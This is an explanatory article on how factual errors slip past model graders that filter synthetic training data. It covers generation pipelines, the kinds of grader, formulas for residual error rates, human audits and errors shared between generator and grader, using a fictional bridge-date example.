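# Factual errors that survive AI grading of synthetic training data

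## How AI-graded training data is made

Synthetic training data is text that a language model writes and developers then use to train a model. Language models learn in two broad stages, pre-training and post-training (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, *LLM Post-Training*, 2025). In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers refine the model's behaviour, partly by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good responses. Writing these pairs by hand is slow and expensive, and models now write them in bulk. Pre-training also uses synthetic text. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a large open model, the biggest category of pre-training text mixes filtered web pages with synthetic ones and makes up about 49% of the tokens in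 the first phase.

Language models sometimes produce false statements, so developers usually check model-written examples before training on them. The generator is the model that writes the candidate examples. The grader, which most papers call a "judge" or "verifier", is the model that scores each candidate or just accepts or rejects it. The same model can be both generator and grader. The filter is the rule that turns the grader's verdict into a decision, such as "keep anything that scores 4 or more out of 5". *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language models as judges, traces the idea to a handful of papers from 2023 and lists filtering training data among its uses.

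Graders pass some wrong examples, called false acceptances, and discard some correct ones, called false rejections.

### From prompt to training example

Suppose the records of a fictional town, Aldermere, show that work on its road bridge began in 1928 and that the bridge opened in 1931. A developer who wants a model to answer questions about local history sends a generator the prompt "When did the Aldermere Bridge open?" The generator returns "The Aldermere Bridge opened in 1928." The answer is fluent, short and on topic, but the date is three years too early.

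The developer's software sends the candidate, which is the question and its answer, to a grader with an instruction to rate the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. The grader's training text contained almost nothing about Aldermere, and the late 1920s is a plausible time for a road bridge to open. The grader returns a 5. The filter keeps every candidate with a 5, so the software puts this one in the model's chat format, with markers for the user's and assistant's turns, and adds it to the training file.

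Fine-tuning then changes the model's parameters so that the stored answer becomes more probable after the question. Kumar and colleagues give the standard quantity that training tries to make small:

L = −Σₜ log P_θ(yₜ | y₍<t₎, X)

Here X is the question, yₜ is the answer's token at position t, y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before it, and θ is the model's parameters. Developers commonly compute the sum over the response alone. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open Japanese models trained this way, with the user's messages left out of the loss. For the bridge, L falls as the model puts more probability on "1928" after the words "opened in". The formula doesn't include the town's records, so once the pair is in the file, training treats it exactly as it treats a true one.

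### What counts as a factual error

A factual error is a wrong claim about something that has a definite right answer. When a generated claim is supposed to agree with a particular document or record, called the source, it is an error if it disagrees with that source. Otherwise, it is an error if it disagrees with the best evidence about the world or, for a calculation, with the correct result. A claim can agree with its source and still be false. If Aldermere's clerk had misdated the opening, an answer copied faithfully from the records would repeat the wrong date.

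Many bad training examples contain no factual error. "It was in 1931 that the bridge, it opened" is badly written but true. Accurate instructions for making a poison are unsafe because they are accurate. "The Aldermere Bridge is the handsomest in the county" is an opinion, which no record could confirm or refute. The question "When did it open?" can't be answered if nothing identifies the bridge. In *DKL* (2026), a paper on teaching models the contents of books, the model Llama 3.1 70B rated question-answer pairs from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and the filter dropped every pair rated below 10. This removed about 71% of the pairs that human readers had marked as ill-formed, but that figure doesn't measure how many false pairs the filter caught.

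Scoring rubrics often don't separate factual accuracy from other qualities. Li and colleagues list six qualities that a model may judge (helpfulness, safety, reliability, relevance, logic and overall quality). Only reliability, which covers faithful content and the admission of uncertainty, comes close to factual accuracy. Liu and colleagues use separate judge prompts for safety and helpfulness. Under the helpfulness prompt, the judge gives a single score from 1 to 10 that covers usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. Because one score covers all six, a detailed answer with factual errors can score higher than a short, correct answer.

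*FineInstructions* (2026) converts pre-training documents into instructions and answers, then filters them with a small judge model of 3.8 billion parameters. The judge's rubric barely addresses factual accuracy. An answer scores 1 if it is off topic and 5 if it addresses the query without extraneous, vague or repetitive content, and the filter keeps scores of 4 and above. The paper reports that in practice the judge also removes answers with no grounding in the source document. Read literally, though, the description of a 5 would fit "The Aldermere Bridge opened in 1928" even if the date were wrong.

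### Self-instruct

Self-instruct turns a few example tasks into many. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one instruction and one worked instance. At every step, their software drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and put them in a prompt that asked OpenAI's GPT-3 for more. GPT-3 then identified which new instructions were classification tasks, meaning tasks with a small set of possible labels. When it wrote instances, it produced the input and then the output for most tasks, but for classification tasks it chose the label first and wrote an input to match, because otherwise the inputs tended to fall under one label. The software added the new instructions to the pool and repeated the process.

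No model graded the results. The filter was a set of simple rules:

- A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one, a measure of shared wording, was below 0.7.
- Instructions with words such as "image" or "graph" went out, since the model could not handle pictures.
- So did instructions that were too long or too short, and instances whose output merely repeated the input.
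- Exact duplicates went out, along with instances that had the same input but different outputs.

The bridge example would pass all of these rules. The last rule is the closest to a test of truth, but it would catch the wrong date only if the generator had also answered "1931" to the same question. After filtering, 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances remained, and a human check of a small sample found many faulty outputs. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data, which GPT-3 itself had written. Its score on a benchmark of 119 tasks that it had not trained on rose from 6.8 to 39.9, nearly matching a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human-written demonstrations. The method spread because it achieved a gain of that size from 175 handwritten tasks.

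Selection by quality came soon afterwards. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) used passages of web text as answers and had a model write an instruction for each. Many of the resulting pairs were poor, so a curation step selected the good ones. Present-day self-instruct pipelines usually apply the grader at the same stage, after the generator has written both question and answer and before anything is added to the training file. The older rule-based filters remain in use alongside grading. *SeRL* (2025) reuses the 0.7 similarity threshold and the lists of forbidden words. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which describes a training set of more than 18 million examples, relies on structural checks, repeated-phrase detection, and keyword patterns that remove politically slanted responses.

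### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling starts from questions that already exist and spends its effort on the answers. The generator answers the same question many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and the filter keeps the attempts that pass a check. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, set it out formally. For a problem x the generator T produces K attempts,

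Y(x) = {y₁, …, y_K}, each drawn from T(· | x),

and the training set receives only

Y⁺(x) = {y in Y(x) : corr(y) = 1},

where corr(y) equals 1 if the final answer is correct. In their own mathematics experiments K is 16, an automatic verifier compares final answers, and a problem with no correct attempt drops out altogether.

Suppose the stored answer to the bridge question is 1931, and sixteen attempts yield "1928" nine times, "1931" five times and "1930" twice. The filter keeps the five that match, so the kept examples are all correct even though the generator was wrong more often than right. This makes the method attractive, and it works even for quite hard questions. If a generator solves a problem only one time in twenty, sixteen independent attempts still have about a 56% chance of including a correct one (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

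In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this method before the current terms for it existed. They prompted a model called GPT-J to write out its reasoning on arithmetic, school mathematics and common-sense questions, and kept the reasoning that ended in the stored answer. Where the model failed, they gave it the right answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there, then removed the hint before training. They fine-tuned the original model on all the reasoning they had kept, used the improved model to write the next batch, and repeated this until the scores stopped rising. Each cycle of generating, grading and training is called a round. Repeated rounds on model output can also degrade a model, an effect that researchers call model collapse. On a common-sense benchmark, the model trained with STaR scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger.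 Zelikman and colleagues state their assumption that reasoning that reaches a correct answer is better than reasoning that doesn't, but a lucky guess after faulty steps passes the same check.

A language model can check the answers instead of a mechanical comparison. In *VSearcher* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced long web-search sessions, and another model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether each final answer was correct. Filtering by these judgments left 1,301 sessions for fine-tuning.

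### Distillation

In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger or stronger. The teacher is the generator. A grader may check the teacher's outputs before the student trains on them, but distillation doesn't require one, and developers who filter the outputs do so for very different purposes.

Some filters check the answer. *Fisher-R1* (2026) trains a student model to carry out statistical hypothesis tests on data, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as teacher. Each exercise has an answer key, and the filter kept a worked analysis only if it correctly decided whether to reject the hypothesis. Any reported p-value (the measure of how surprising the data would be under that hypothesis) also had to fall on the correct side of 0.05 and within a factor of ten of the key's value. Of 4,611 analyses, 3,851 (83.5%) passed.

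Other filters check the form of a response. The rejection rules in *RubricEM* (2026), where Gemini 3.1 Pro is the teacher, remove responses that lack the closing marker of the final answer, contain two tool errors in a row, or skip the web search. The last rule has some indirect bearing on truth because it removes answers that the teacher gave from memory, but it doesn't compare any answer with what a search found.

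Some filters have nothing to do with quality. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* draws on a public set of more than 97,000 research sessions written by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. NVIDIA's developers used about 21,700 of them, and the filter they describe removed examples whose licences did not clearly allow commercial use. The word "filtered" in a technical report is therefore weak evidence of quality unless the filtering criteria are known.

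### Four kinds of grader

Whether a grader can catch "1928" depends less on the pipeline than on what the grader can compare the answer with. Li and colleagues write a judge as a function J that takes one or more candidates and returns a score, a ranking or a selection. Adding the judge's other inputs to this notation distinguishes the main cases. Let q be the question and a the answer.

An answer-only grader computes J(q, a). It can use only the wording of the answer and what its training left in its parameters. It will reject "The Aldermere Bridge opened in 1728" because that date is absurd for a motor road, but it may well accept 1928. Its great advantage is that it works on any question, including one that a generator has just made up.

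A grader with a reference answer computes J(q, a, a\*), where a\* is a stored answer that developers assume to be correct. If the stored answer is 1931, the grader rejects 1928. Often a few lines of ordinary code can compare the two answers. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a Tencent report on a model for robots, describes using fixed rules wherever software can read off the answer, such as a number, a choice or a position in an image. Open-ended answers are instead graded by a language model that receives the question, the response and the reference. Grading against a reference works only if someone has stored an answer and that answer is correct.

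A grader with the source computes J(q, a, s), where s is the source document or record. Given the Aldermere file, it can find the error if it connects "opened" with 1931 and not with the other date on the page. The source can also be an image. In the Tencent pipeline, a model critic scores whether the reasoning steps are grounded in the image that the question is about. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a cruder version for translated safety data. Software translated each example back into English and compared it with the original, and a filter dropped examples with a similarity below 0.8, about 10 to 15% per language. Li and colleagues also describe judges that look up evidence in a document collection or with a search engine.

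Majority voting does not need a judge. The generator answers the question several times, software counts the answers, and the most common one becomes a pseudo-label, which the pipeline treats as correct because the samples agree, with no outside check. The vote therefore measures consistency. Suppose the filter requires at least six matching answers from ten independent attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of giving the wrong date "1928", that date passes the filter about 5% of the time, but if the chance is 70%, it passes about 85% of the time. Voting is thus good at removing scattered mistakes but bad at removing habitual ones. Deng and colleagues found such habitual mistakes on problems where their generator failed often and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. Some pipelines use votes for a different purpose. *SeRL* drops questions with very high or very low agreement to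 keep those of suitable difficulty.

Developers can combine these checks. The Tencent pipeline generates four attempts per question, checks the final answer against the reference, sends the reasoning to the critic, and favours questions on which the surviving attempts agree. It produced about a million examples.

### Two pipelines from 2026

LLM-jp-4 is a clear case of answer-only grading at scale. Liu and colleagues gathered prompts from about twenty collections in English and Japanese and had gpt-oss-120b write the reasoning and final answer for most of them, at low, medium and high levels of effort. They then removed responses in the wrong format and questions about the model itself. Finally, they had gpt-oss-120b rate each response from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and kept only the responses that scored 5 on all five. They mention neither a reference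 answer nor a source in their description of this step.

So the same model wrote the answers and graded them. This makes shared errors more likely, which are mistakes that the generator and grader both make and the grader therefore does not flag. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Han, Zhang and Yang, 2026), a theoretical review, lists using the same model as generator and monitor among the structural reasons why models fail to learn reliably from their own output.

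Most responses passed the three filters, despite the requirement of five perfect scores. From 105,120 prompts in one general collection, the filters together kept 74,612 responses (71%) at low effort and 95,585 (91%) at high effort. From 50,000 mathematics prompts, they kept 54% at low effort and 63% at high effort. These percentages don't measure the residual error rate, which is the share of kept examples that are wrong. A high share kept could mean that the answers were good or that the grader was lenient. Finding the residual error rate requires an audit, which checks a sample against evidence independent of both the generator and the grader.

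The same project used a current form of self-instruct. Its developers wrote 2,243 school mathematics problems by hand, then asked gpt-oss-120b for about a hundred variations on each that changed the numbers or the people's names. A model judge discarded variations with wrong reasoning or answers, leaving roughly 150,000 problems.

In *MatVerse*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of 149,792 examples to specialise a model in materials science, and chose each check according to the evidence that came with the question. Where a reference answer existed, teacher models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.7-Max, solved the problem without seeing it, retrying up to a limit, and rule-based software kept the solutions that matched. Where there was a trusted answer but no reasoning, the teacher received the answer and wrote steps that led to it, much as in *STaR*. The team also created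 new problems by changing the values, materials or conditions in existing ones. Because the stored answers no longer applied, the teacher produced ten solutions to each new problem, and the filter required at least six to agree.

Those precautions applied only to the text problems, which account for 30,639 examples, a fifth of the corpus. The rest are questions about scientific images. A teacher model received each image with its caption and figure note, and wrote the question, the answer and a short explanation in a single step. A source was therefore available, but the check that decided which pairs to keep concerned their format. It removed 14 of the 119,167 pairs the teacher wrote. A further test flagged questions whose wording overlapped with a benchmark, but these were kept.

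## How many errors a filter leaves, and how to measure them

The residual error rate, the share of kept examples that are wrong, depends on three quantities: the share of candidates that are correct (a), the share of correct candidates that the grader accepts (t), and the share of wrong candidates that it accepts (e, the false acceptance rate). A developer running a pipeline directly observes only the pass rate, the share of all candidates that the grader accepts.

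### The filter as a classifier

Suppose the developer of the Aldermere model collects 1,000 answers about local history, of which 800 are correct, so a = 80%. The grader accepts 95% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The filter therefore keeps 760 correct answers and 60 wrong ones, and the residual error rate is 60 out of 820, or 7.3%. In general, candidates that are correct and kept make up a share at of the total, and candidates that are wrong and kept make up a share (1 − a)e. The residual error rate r is then

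r = (1 − a)e / (at + (1 − a)e)

Now suppose the questions get harder and only 400 of the 1,000 answers are correct. The same grader keeps 380 correct answers and 180 wrong ones, so 32% of the training file is wrong. The grader is no worse than before, but it had three times as many wrong answers to judge and half as many correct ones. (Graders also tend to accept a larger share of wrong answers on hard problems, which would push the figure higher still.) With t fixed at 95% and e at 30%, the results run as follows:

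| Wrong before filtering | Pass rate | Wrong after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.8% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 82% | 7.3% |
| 40% | 69% | 17.4% |
| 60% | 56% | 32.1% |
| 80% | 43% | 55.8% |

The pattern is easier to see in odds, the ratio of wrong examples to correct ones:

r / (1 − r) = (1 − a)/a × e/t

Filtering multiplies the odds of an error by e/t. For this grader e/t is 0.32, so filtering cuts the odds to about a third, whatever share of the candidates is wrong. Reducing the error rate from 20% of candidates to 1% of the training file, with t still at 95%, would require e below 4%. A stricter grader helps only if e falls proportionally more than t. If a new prompt makes the grader reject half of the correct answers it previously accepted but still accept as many wrong ones, the residual error rate in the first example rises from 7.3% to 13.6%.

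Developers seldom publish a, the base rate of correct candidates. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives one of the few measurements for pre-training text. It describes a pipeline that writes new documents by learning how real documents relate to one another, with no human step to remove false content. Factual errors appeared in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in a smaller run and 8.7% in a larger run with more real text to learn from, compared with 1.8% of real documents. About a third of the synthetic documents, such as personal reminiscences about nobody in particular, had no factual status. Leaving those out raises the synthetic error rates to 23% and 13%. The grader in the example above would reduce these to about 8.6% and 4.4%.

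### Why agreement with people is not enough

Papers that validate a grader usually report how often it agrees with human raters. Both false acceptances and false rejections lower this agreement rate, but only false acceptances put errors in the training data.

A benchmark on Korean fire-safety law provides the numbers to show the difference. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, collected questions that members of the public had sent to the National Fire Agency, along with the agency's official replies. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the questions, and GPT-4o also graded the answers as correct or incorrect, with the official reply as its reference answer. Two of the researchers then rated GPT-4o's answers themselves, using the official replies and the relevant legal texts. Their ratings agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance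 would produce). As shares of all answers, the results were:

| | People: correct | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The AI grader agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers. The same table shows that it accepted 85% of the correct answers (t = 61.2/72.0) and 3.2% of the wrong ones (e = 0.9/28.0). Chae and colleagues built a benchmark rather than a training set, but a filter that kept only the accepted answers would have a residual error rate of 1.4% (0.9/62.1), down from 28% before filtering.

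If the two error rates were swapped, so that the grader wrongly accepted 10.8% of candidates and wrongly rejected 0.9%, agreement would still be 88.3%, but the residual error rate would be 13.2%, nine times as high. Kappa would fall only from 0.74 to 0.67. If 95% of candidates are correct, a grader that accepts everything agrees with people 95% of the time but removes no errors.

The low e in the fire-safety case is a good result, especially since the same model wrote and graded the answers. The official reply probably explains much of it, because the grader could check each answer against that reply instead of relying only on its own knowledge. The false acceptances that Chae and colleagues examined were generic answers that left out a necessary detail, such as the Ministry of National Defense. The false rejections occurred mostly where the official reply was brief and the model's answer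 was more detailed. A filter like this would therefore discard some of the more specific correct answers along with the wrong ones.

### What a human sample can establish

The most direct way to find the residual error rate is to have qualified people check a random sample of the kept examples. This doesn't require knowing a, t or e, and it gives both an estimate of the rate and an upper bound on it.

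*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned mathematics problems into small programs that generate new problems. For each original problem, GPT-5 wrote a version of the question with blanks for its numbers and names, code that fills the blanks with suitable values, and a program that computes the answer. Once the answer program had reproduced the original problem's known answer, it could label any number of new variants for benchmarks or training data. Six auditors with science and mathematics PhDs solved competition-level variants without seeing the code, and found no errors in 209 of them.

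A population can contain errors even if a sample from it has none. If a share r of all such variants were wrong, 209 independent draws would all be correct with probability (1 − r)²⁰⁹. That probability falls below 5% once r exceeds 1.4%, so 1.4% is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. But the draws weren't fully independent: the 209 variants came from 149 families, and every variant in a family uses the same answer program, so a bug in one program could make several variants wrong. Counting each family once, Cheng and colleagues put the bound at 2.0%.

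If auditors find no errors in a sample of n independent items, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/n. To show that fewer than 1% of examples are wrong, a developer needs about 300 checked examples with no errors. To show that fewer than 0.1% are wrong, the developer needs about 3,000. The calculation also assumes that the auditors catch every error in the sample. If they caught only 80%, the bound of 1.4% would become 1.8%.

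The bound applies only to the kind of item the auditors sampled. Cheng and colleagues also made "hardened" problems, which change the computation itself and so have no known answer to check the program against. The program still computed the answer, but a GPT-5 grader had to check it. The grader was given each problem five times, twice with the program's answer and three times with a slightly altered one, and the problem passed if at least four of the five verdicts were right. On 50 calibration items, this rule gave one false acceptance and three false rejections. Requiring all five verdicts to be right removed the false acceptance but rejected eleven more correct items, for a total of fourteen false rejections.

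Despite the rate of one false acceptance in 50, human auditors at first accepted only 1,733 (75.4%) of the 2,299 hardened problems that had passed the automatic checks. Repairs and a second audit raised the total to 2,187. The 24.6% initially rejected is not a rate of wrong answers alone, because some of those problems had ambiguous wording or had become trivial. A test with altered answers is poorly suited to find such faults. Acceptance was even lower where the pipeline picked the problem that a grader ranked hardest out of up to five. Among problems derived from one olympiad-level benchmark, auditors initially accepted 54% of those picked this way and 64% of the others. Problems from the other two sources differed in the same direction. A plausible reason is that faulty problems also look hard.

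When a sample does contain errors, estimates have a lower bound as well as an upper one. *MeditronFO* (2026), which documents a pipeline for clinical language models, reports that a clinician found factual errors in 6 of 60 items from an earlier version of its synthetic corpus, a rate of 10% with a 95% interval from 5% to 20%. Two model graders, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, examined the same items, and each missed three of the six errors. That puts e at 50% for each grader, but six wrong items are far too few to measure it well, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 12% to 88%. For a corpus with 10% errors and a grader with t = 95%, that range gives a residual error rate of 1.4% to 9.3%. A random sample from a fairly clean corpus contains few wrong items, so measuring e well requires finding or making more of them.

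### Recovering the correct share from the pass rate

People can check hundreds of examples, while a grader can check millions. If a human-labelled sample has already supplied t and e, the pass rate p on a large batch reveals how many candidates are correct. The pass rate combines the accepted correct candidates and the accepted wrong ones:

p = at + (1 − a)e = e + a(t − e)

Solving for a gives

a = (p − e) / (t − e)

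In the first Aldermere example the pass rate is 82%, so a = (0.82 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30) = 0.52/0.65 = 80%, which matches the share the example started with. In the harder example the pass rate is 56%, so a = 0.26/0.65 = 40%. Once a is known, the residual error rate is 1 − at/p.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test, and epidemiologists have used it since. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders, where t is the grader's sensitivity and 1 − e its specificity. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the pass rate and in both error rates. They also show that the raw pass rate is a biased estimate of a, the correct share. With t = 90% and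 e = 30%, the pass rate is too high when a is below 75% and too low when a is above 75%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, applied this correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of review comments made the same criticism. GPT-5.4's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%, so t = 87.1% and e = 3.2%. With those values, a raw match rate of 5% becomes about 2%, because most of the apparent matches are mistakes, while a raw rate of 20% hardly changes. In the study, too, the correction changed the results most where matches were rare.

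The correction becomes unstable when t and e are close together, because any sampling error in the pass rate is divided by t − e. A two-point error becomes a three-point error when the gap is 0.65 and a twenty-point error when it is 0.1. If t equals e, the grader accepts correct and wrong candidates at the same rate, and the formula divides by zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader that monitored agents carrying out customers' transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a grader reports no failures, its verdicts alone cannot put an upper limit on the true failure rate. When it reports some, *Catching One in Five* suggests that the true number might be three to six times higher, but offers this only as an order of magnitude. Nobody had measured how often the grader flagged good turns, and its recall was a share of failure patterns, while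 the reported rate was a share of turns.

The correction can fail when t and e were measured on answers from a different generator. Lee and colleagues prove that it still works if the share of correct answers changes, as long as t and e stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that condition on biology questions from a standard benchmark, using answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the grader, the raw pass rates put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with the same t and e for both models put it 33 points behind. The grader was much better at distinguishing correct from wrong answers for Qwen (t − e = 0.38) than for Gemma (0.09). A second grader also reversed the ranking.

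A developer who measures t and e once and then changes the generator takes this risk, and in a repeated pipeline the generator changes every round. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model, reporting t − e with its uncertainty, and weakening the claim when the gap is small. Another method starts from human labels on each model's own answers and uses the grader's verdicts only to adjust them. In biology, it got the direction right but still put Gemma about 15 points ahead.

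To be worth using, the correction must also estimate a more precisely than the same number of human labels would on their own. Suppose the Aldermere developer has people label 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to estimate t and e, and then runs the grader on an unlimited number of others. The estimate of a would be 80% plus or minus about 6 points, according to the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use. Labelling 200 randomly chosen answers without using the grader would give plus or minus 5.5 points. Their analysis implies that a grader equally reliable on correct and wrong answers must be right on more than about 85% of each before the correction can do better than human labels alone. None of the seven graders they tested on human preferences between chatbot responses was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

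Combining human labels with the AI grader's labels helps somewhat. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true failure rate and the grader's error rates together, restricting the error rates to ranges that the human labels support. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the main existing methods, and by up to about 30% when examples were also grouped by the grader's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

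### Audits of finished training sets

Published audits have found filtered data to be anywhere from very clean to quite poor, and they define an error in different ways. *Firefly* (2026) builds tasks that teach models to call software tools. Annotators examined 50 tasks that the grader had passed and 50 that it had rejected, in random order and without knowing which were which. They found that 78% of the passed tasks and 38% of the rejected ones had clear instructions, a single defensible answer and a correct label. The grader was clearly better than chance at separating good tasks from bad, but 22% of the tasks it passed had at least one fault, with a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 35%.

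A developer who knows the pass rate can calculate t and e by also auditing the rejected tasks. If the *Firefly* grader passed half of all candidates, the audit implies t = 67% and e = 26%. If it passed 90%, t would be 95% and e would be 76%. The residual rate is 22% in both cases, so a developer who only wants to know what share of the training file is wrong can audit the kept examples alone.

Results were better in *Dual Optimal* (2026), which builds training examples that include deliberately flawed responses for contrast. Two stages of filtering removed 8.8% of candidates. Among those accepted, a human annotator found an invalid scenario in 2.4%, while a separate model grader flagged 5.6%. *Dual Optimal* treats the human figure as more reliable because the model's rates were higher on all nine criteria. An oversensitive grader would explain that pattern, but so would a single annotator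 who missed problems. The two figures could serve as a rough range.

The cleanest large set comes from *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to research questions on the web. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each task and a tree of criteria for a good answer. For tasks with verifiable answers, GPT-5 turned the tree into a Python program that scores answers on each criterion. Automatic checks reduced these tasks from 17,000 to 5,934. A teacher model then attempted them, and only attempts with a perfect score entered the fine-tuning set.

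Ten annotators inspected 100 of the verifiable tasks in that set, spending over an hour on each. Some tasks had more than 100 criteria and 2,000 lines of scoring code. All 100 final answers were correct, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong answers is about 3%. The scoring program matched the task in 97 cases. Five other annotators checked 100 open-ended tasks and passed 98 of the final reports. One of the remaining reports left out key criteria and the other had repetitive paragraphs, so neither failed because of a false statement. The audit covers only the fine-tuning set. Another 864 verifiable tasks, on which the teacher never succeeded, went into reinforcement learning, where a model trains on scores for its own attempts. The teacher may have failed some of these because the scoring program was faulty, so the share of programs that match their tasks may be lower than 97% there.

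Xie and colleagues also compared 110 of the scoring programs' verdicts with human judgments and found agreement in 108 cases, or 98.2%. Both disagreements were false acceptances. The programs rejected no correct answer, so the estimate of t is 100%. But e is 2 divided by the number of wrong answers among the 110, which the comparison doesn't include. It would be 5% if 40 answers were wrong and 50% if 4 were. The 98.2% agreement therefore adds little to the evidence from the 100 checked answers that this training set is clean.

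An audit can also show what to fix. In *X-Coder* (2026), a pipeline for competitive programming, models write the problems, solutions and tests, and a two-part check selects the solution and settles the expected outputs by vote. People examined 150 of the resulting tasks and found that 12.7% had a wrong solution and 12.7% had wrong expected outputs. Of the wrong outputs, 94% came from problems that asked for a function without specifying its input and output format, and whose tests expected an empty result. A simple rule now rejects every task with that fault. By the audit's figures, this would leave about 1% of tasks with wrong expected outputs.

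## Errors the generator and the grader share

The calculations so far took the false acceptance rate e as given, but it depends heavily on how much the grader's mistakes overlap with the generator's. If the generator writes that the Aldermere Bridge opened in 1928, a grader that learned the correct date, 1931, will reject the answer, but a grader that also learned 1928 will pass it. Raising the pass mark from 4 to 5 won't help in the second case, because the grader finds nothing to mark down.

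### The formula for shared error

Each question in a set is paired with one false claim that a model might plausibly make, such as "The Aldermere Bridge opened in 1928". The generator errs on a question if it writes that claim, and the grader errs if it would accept it. A shared error is a question on which both err.

Let p₁ be the share of items on which the generator errs, p₂ the share on which the grader errs, and ρ the correlation between their errors across items. The correlation is 0 if the two models err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The share of all items that are shared errors is then

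S = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The term p₁p₂ is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the other term is the extra overlap from correlation. The formula follows from the definition of a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use it in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study pairs of models that check each other.

Suppose the generator and the grader each get 100 of 1,000 items wrong. If their errors are independent, they share 10, so 10% of the generator's errors pass the filter. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the share of items both get wrong is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 37 items, so 37% of the generator's errors pass. If the grader also accepts 95% of the correct answers, the error rate falls from 10% before filtering to 1.2% with independent errors and 4.1% with correlated errors.

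Dividing S by p₁ gives the false acceptance rate itself:

e = p₂ + ρ√(p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − p₁)/p₁)

For a generator that errs on 10% of items, the share of its errors that pass is:

| Correlation | Grader errs on 10% | Grader errs on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 38% |

A grader that errs half as often as another is no better a filter if its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the generator's and the weaker grader's have a correlation of 0.3. Improving the generator can also reduce the share of its errors that the grader catches. If the generator's error rate falls from 10% to 5% while the grader's stays at 10% and the correlation at 0.3, the share of generator errors that pass rises from 37% to 49%. The training file still gets cleaner, with about 25 shared errors per 1,000 items instead of 37.

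The formula describes two models judging the same fixed claims, which simplifies what happens when one model grades another's writing. A real generator can be wrong in many ways. If it dates the bridge to 1928 and the grader's training points to 1930, both models are wrong, but the grader will probably reject the answer. Using the rates at which two models get questions wrong in the formula would therefore overstate the shared error. Checking can also be easier than answering, as when a grader substitutes a proposed solution back into an equation. However, the generator tends to produce the false claims that a language model rates as most probable, which increases the shared error. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more strongly on a model's own output than on the fixed claims they used, but they did not test this.

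### How often models give the same wrong answer

A grader that relies on its own knowledge passes a wrong answer mainly when it would have given the same wrong answer itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured, for each pair of models, how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong. They used published results from two leaderboards, one with 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models' answers to 14,042.

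When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option an average of 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the smaller. Models that picked among the wrong options at random would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time (most questions on the larger leaderboard had ten options, and those on the smaller had four). Every pair of models on the larger leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the smaller agreed more often than that.

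Random picking is a weak baseline, because multiple-choice questions are written with wrong options that are meant to be tempting. Some of the agreement may come from good distractors rather than from anything the models have in common. This makes little difference for a filter, since the grader passes an error it shares with the generator, whatever the cause. The format matters more, because a question with four options allows only three wrong answers, while an open question about a date allows hundreds. The 60% figure therefore probably overstates how often two models would write the same wrong date.

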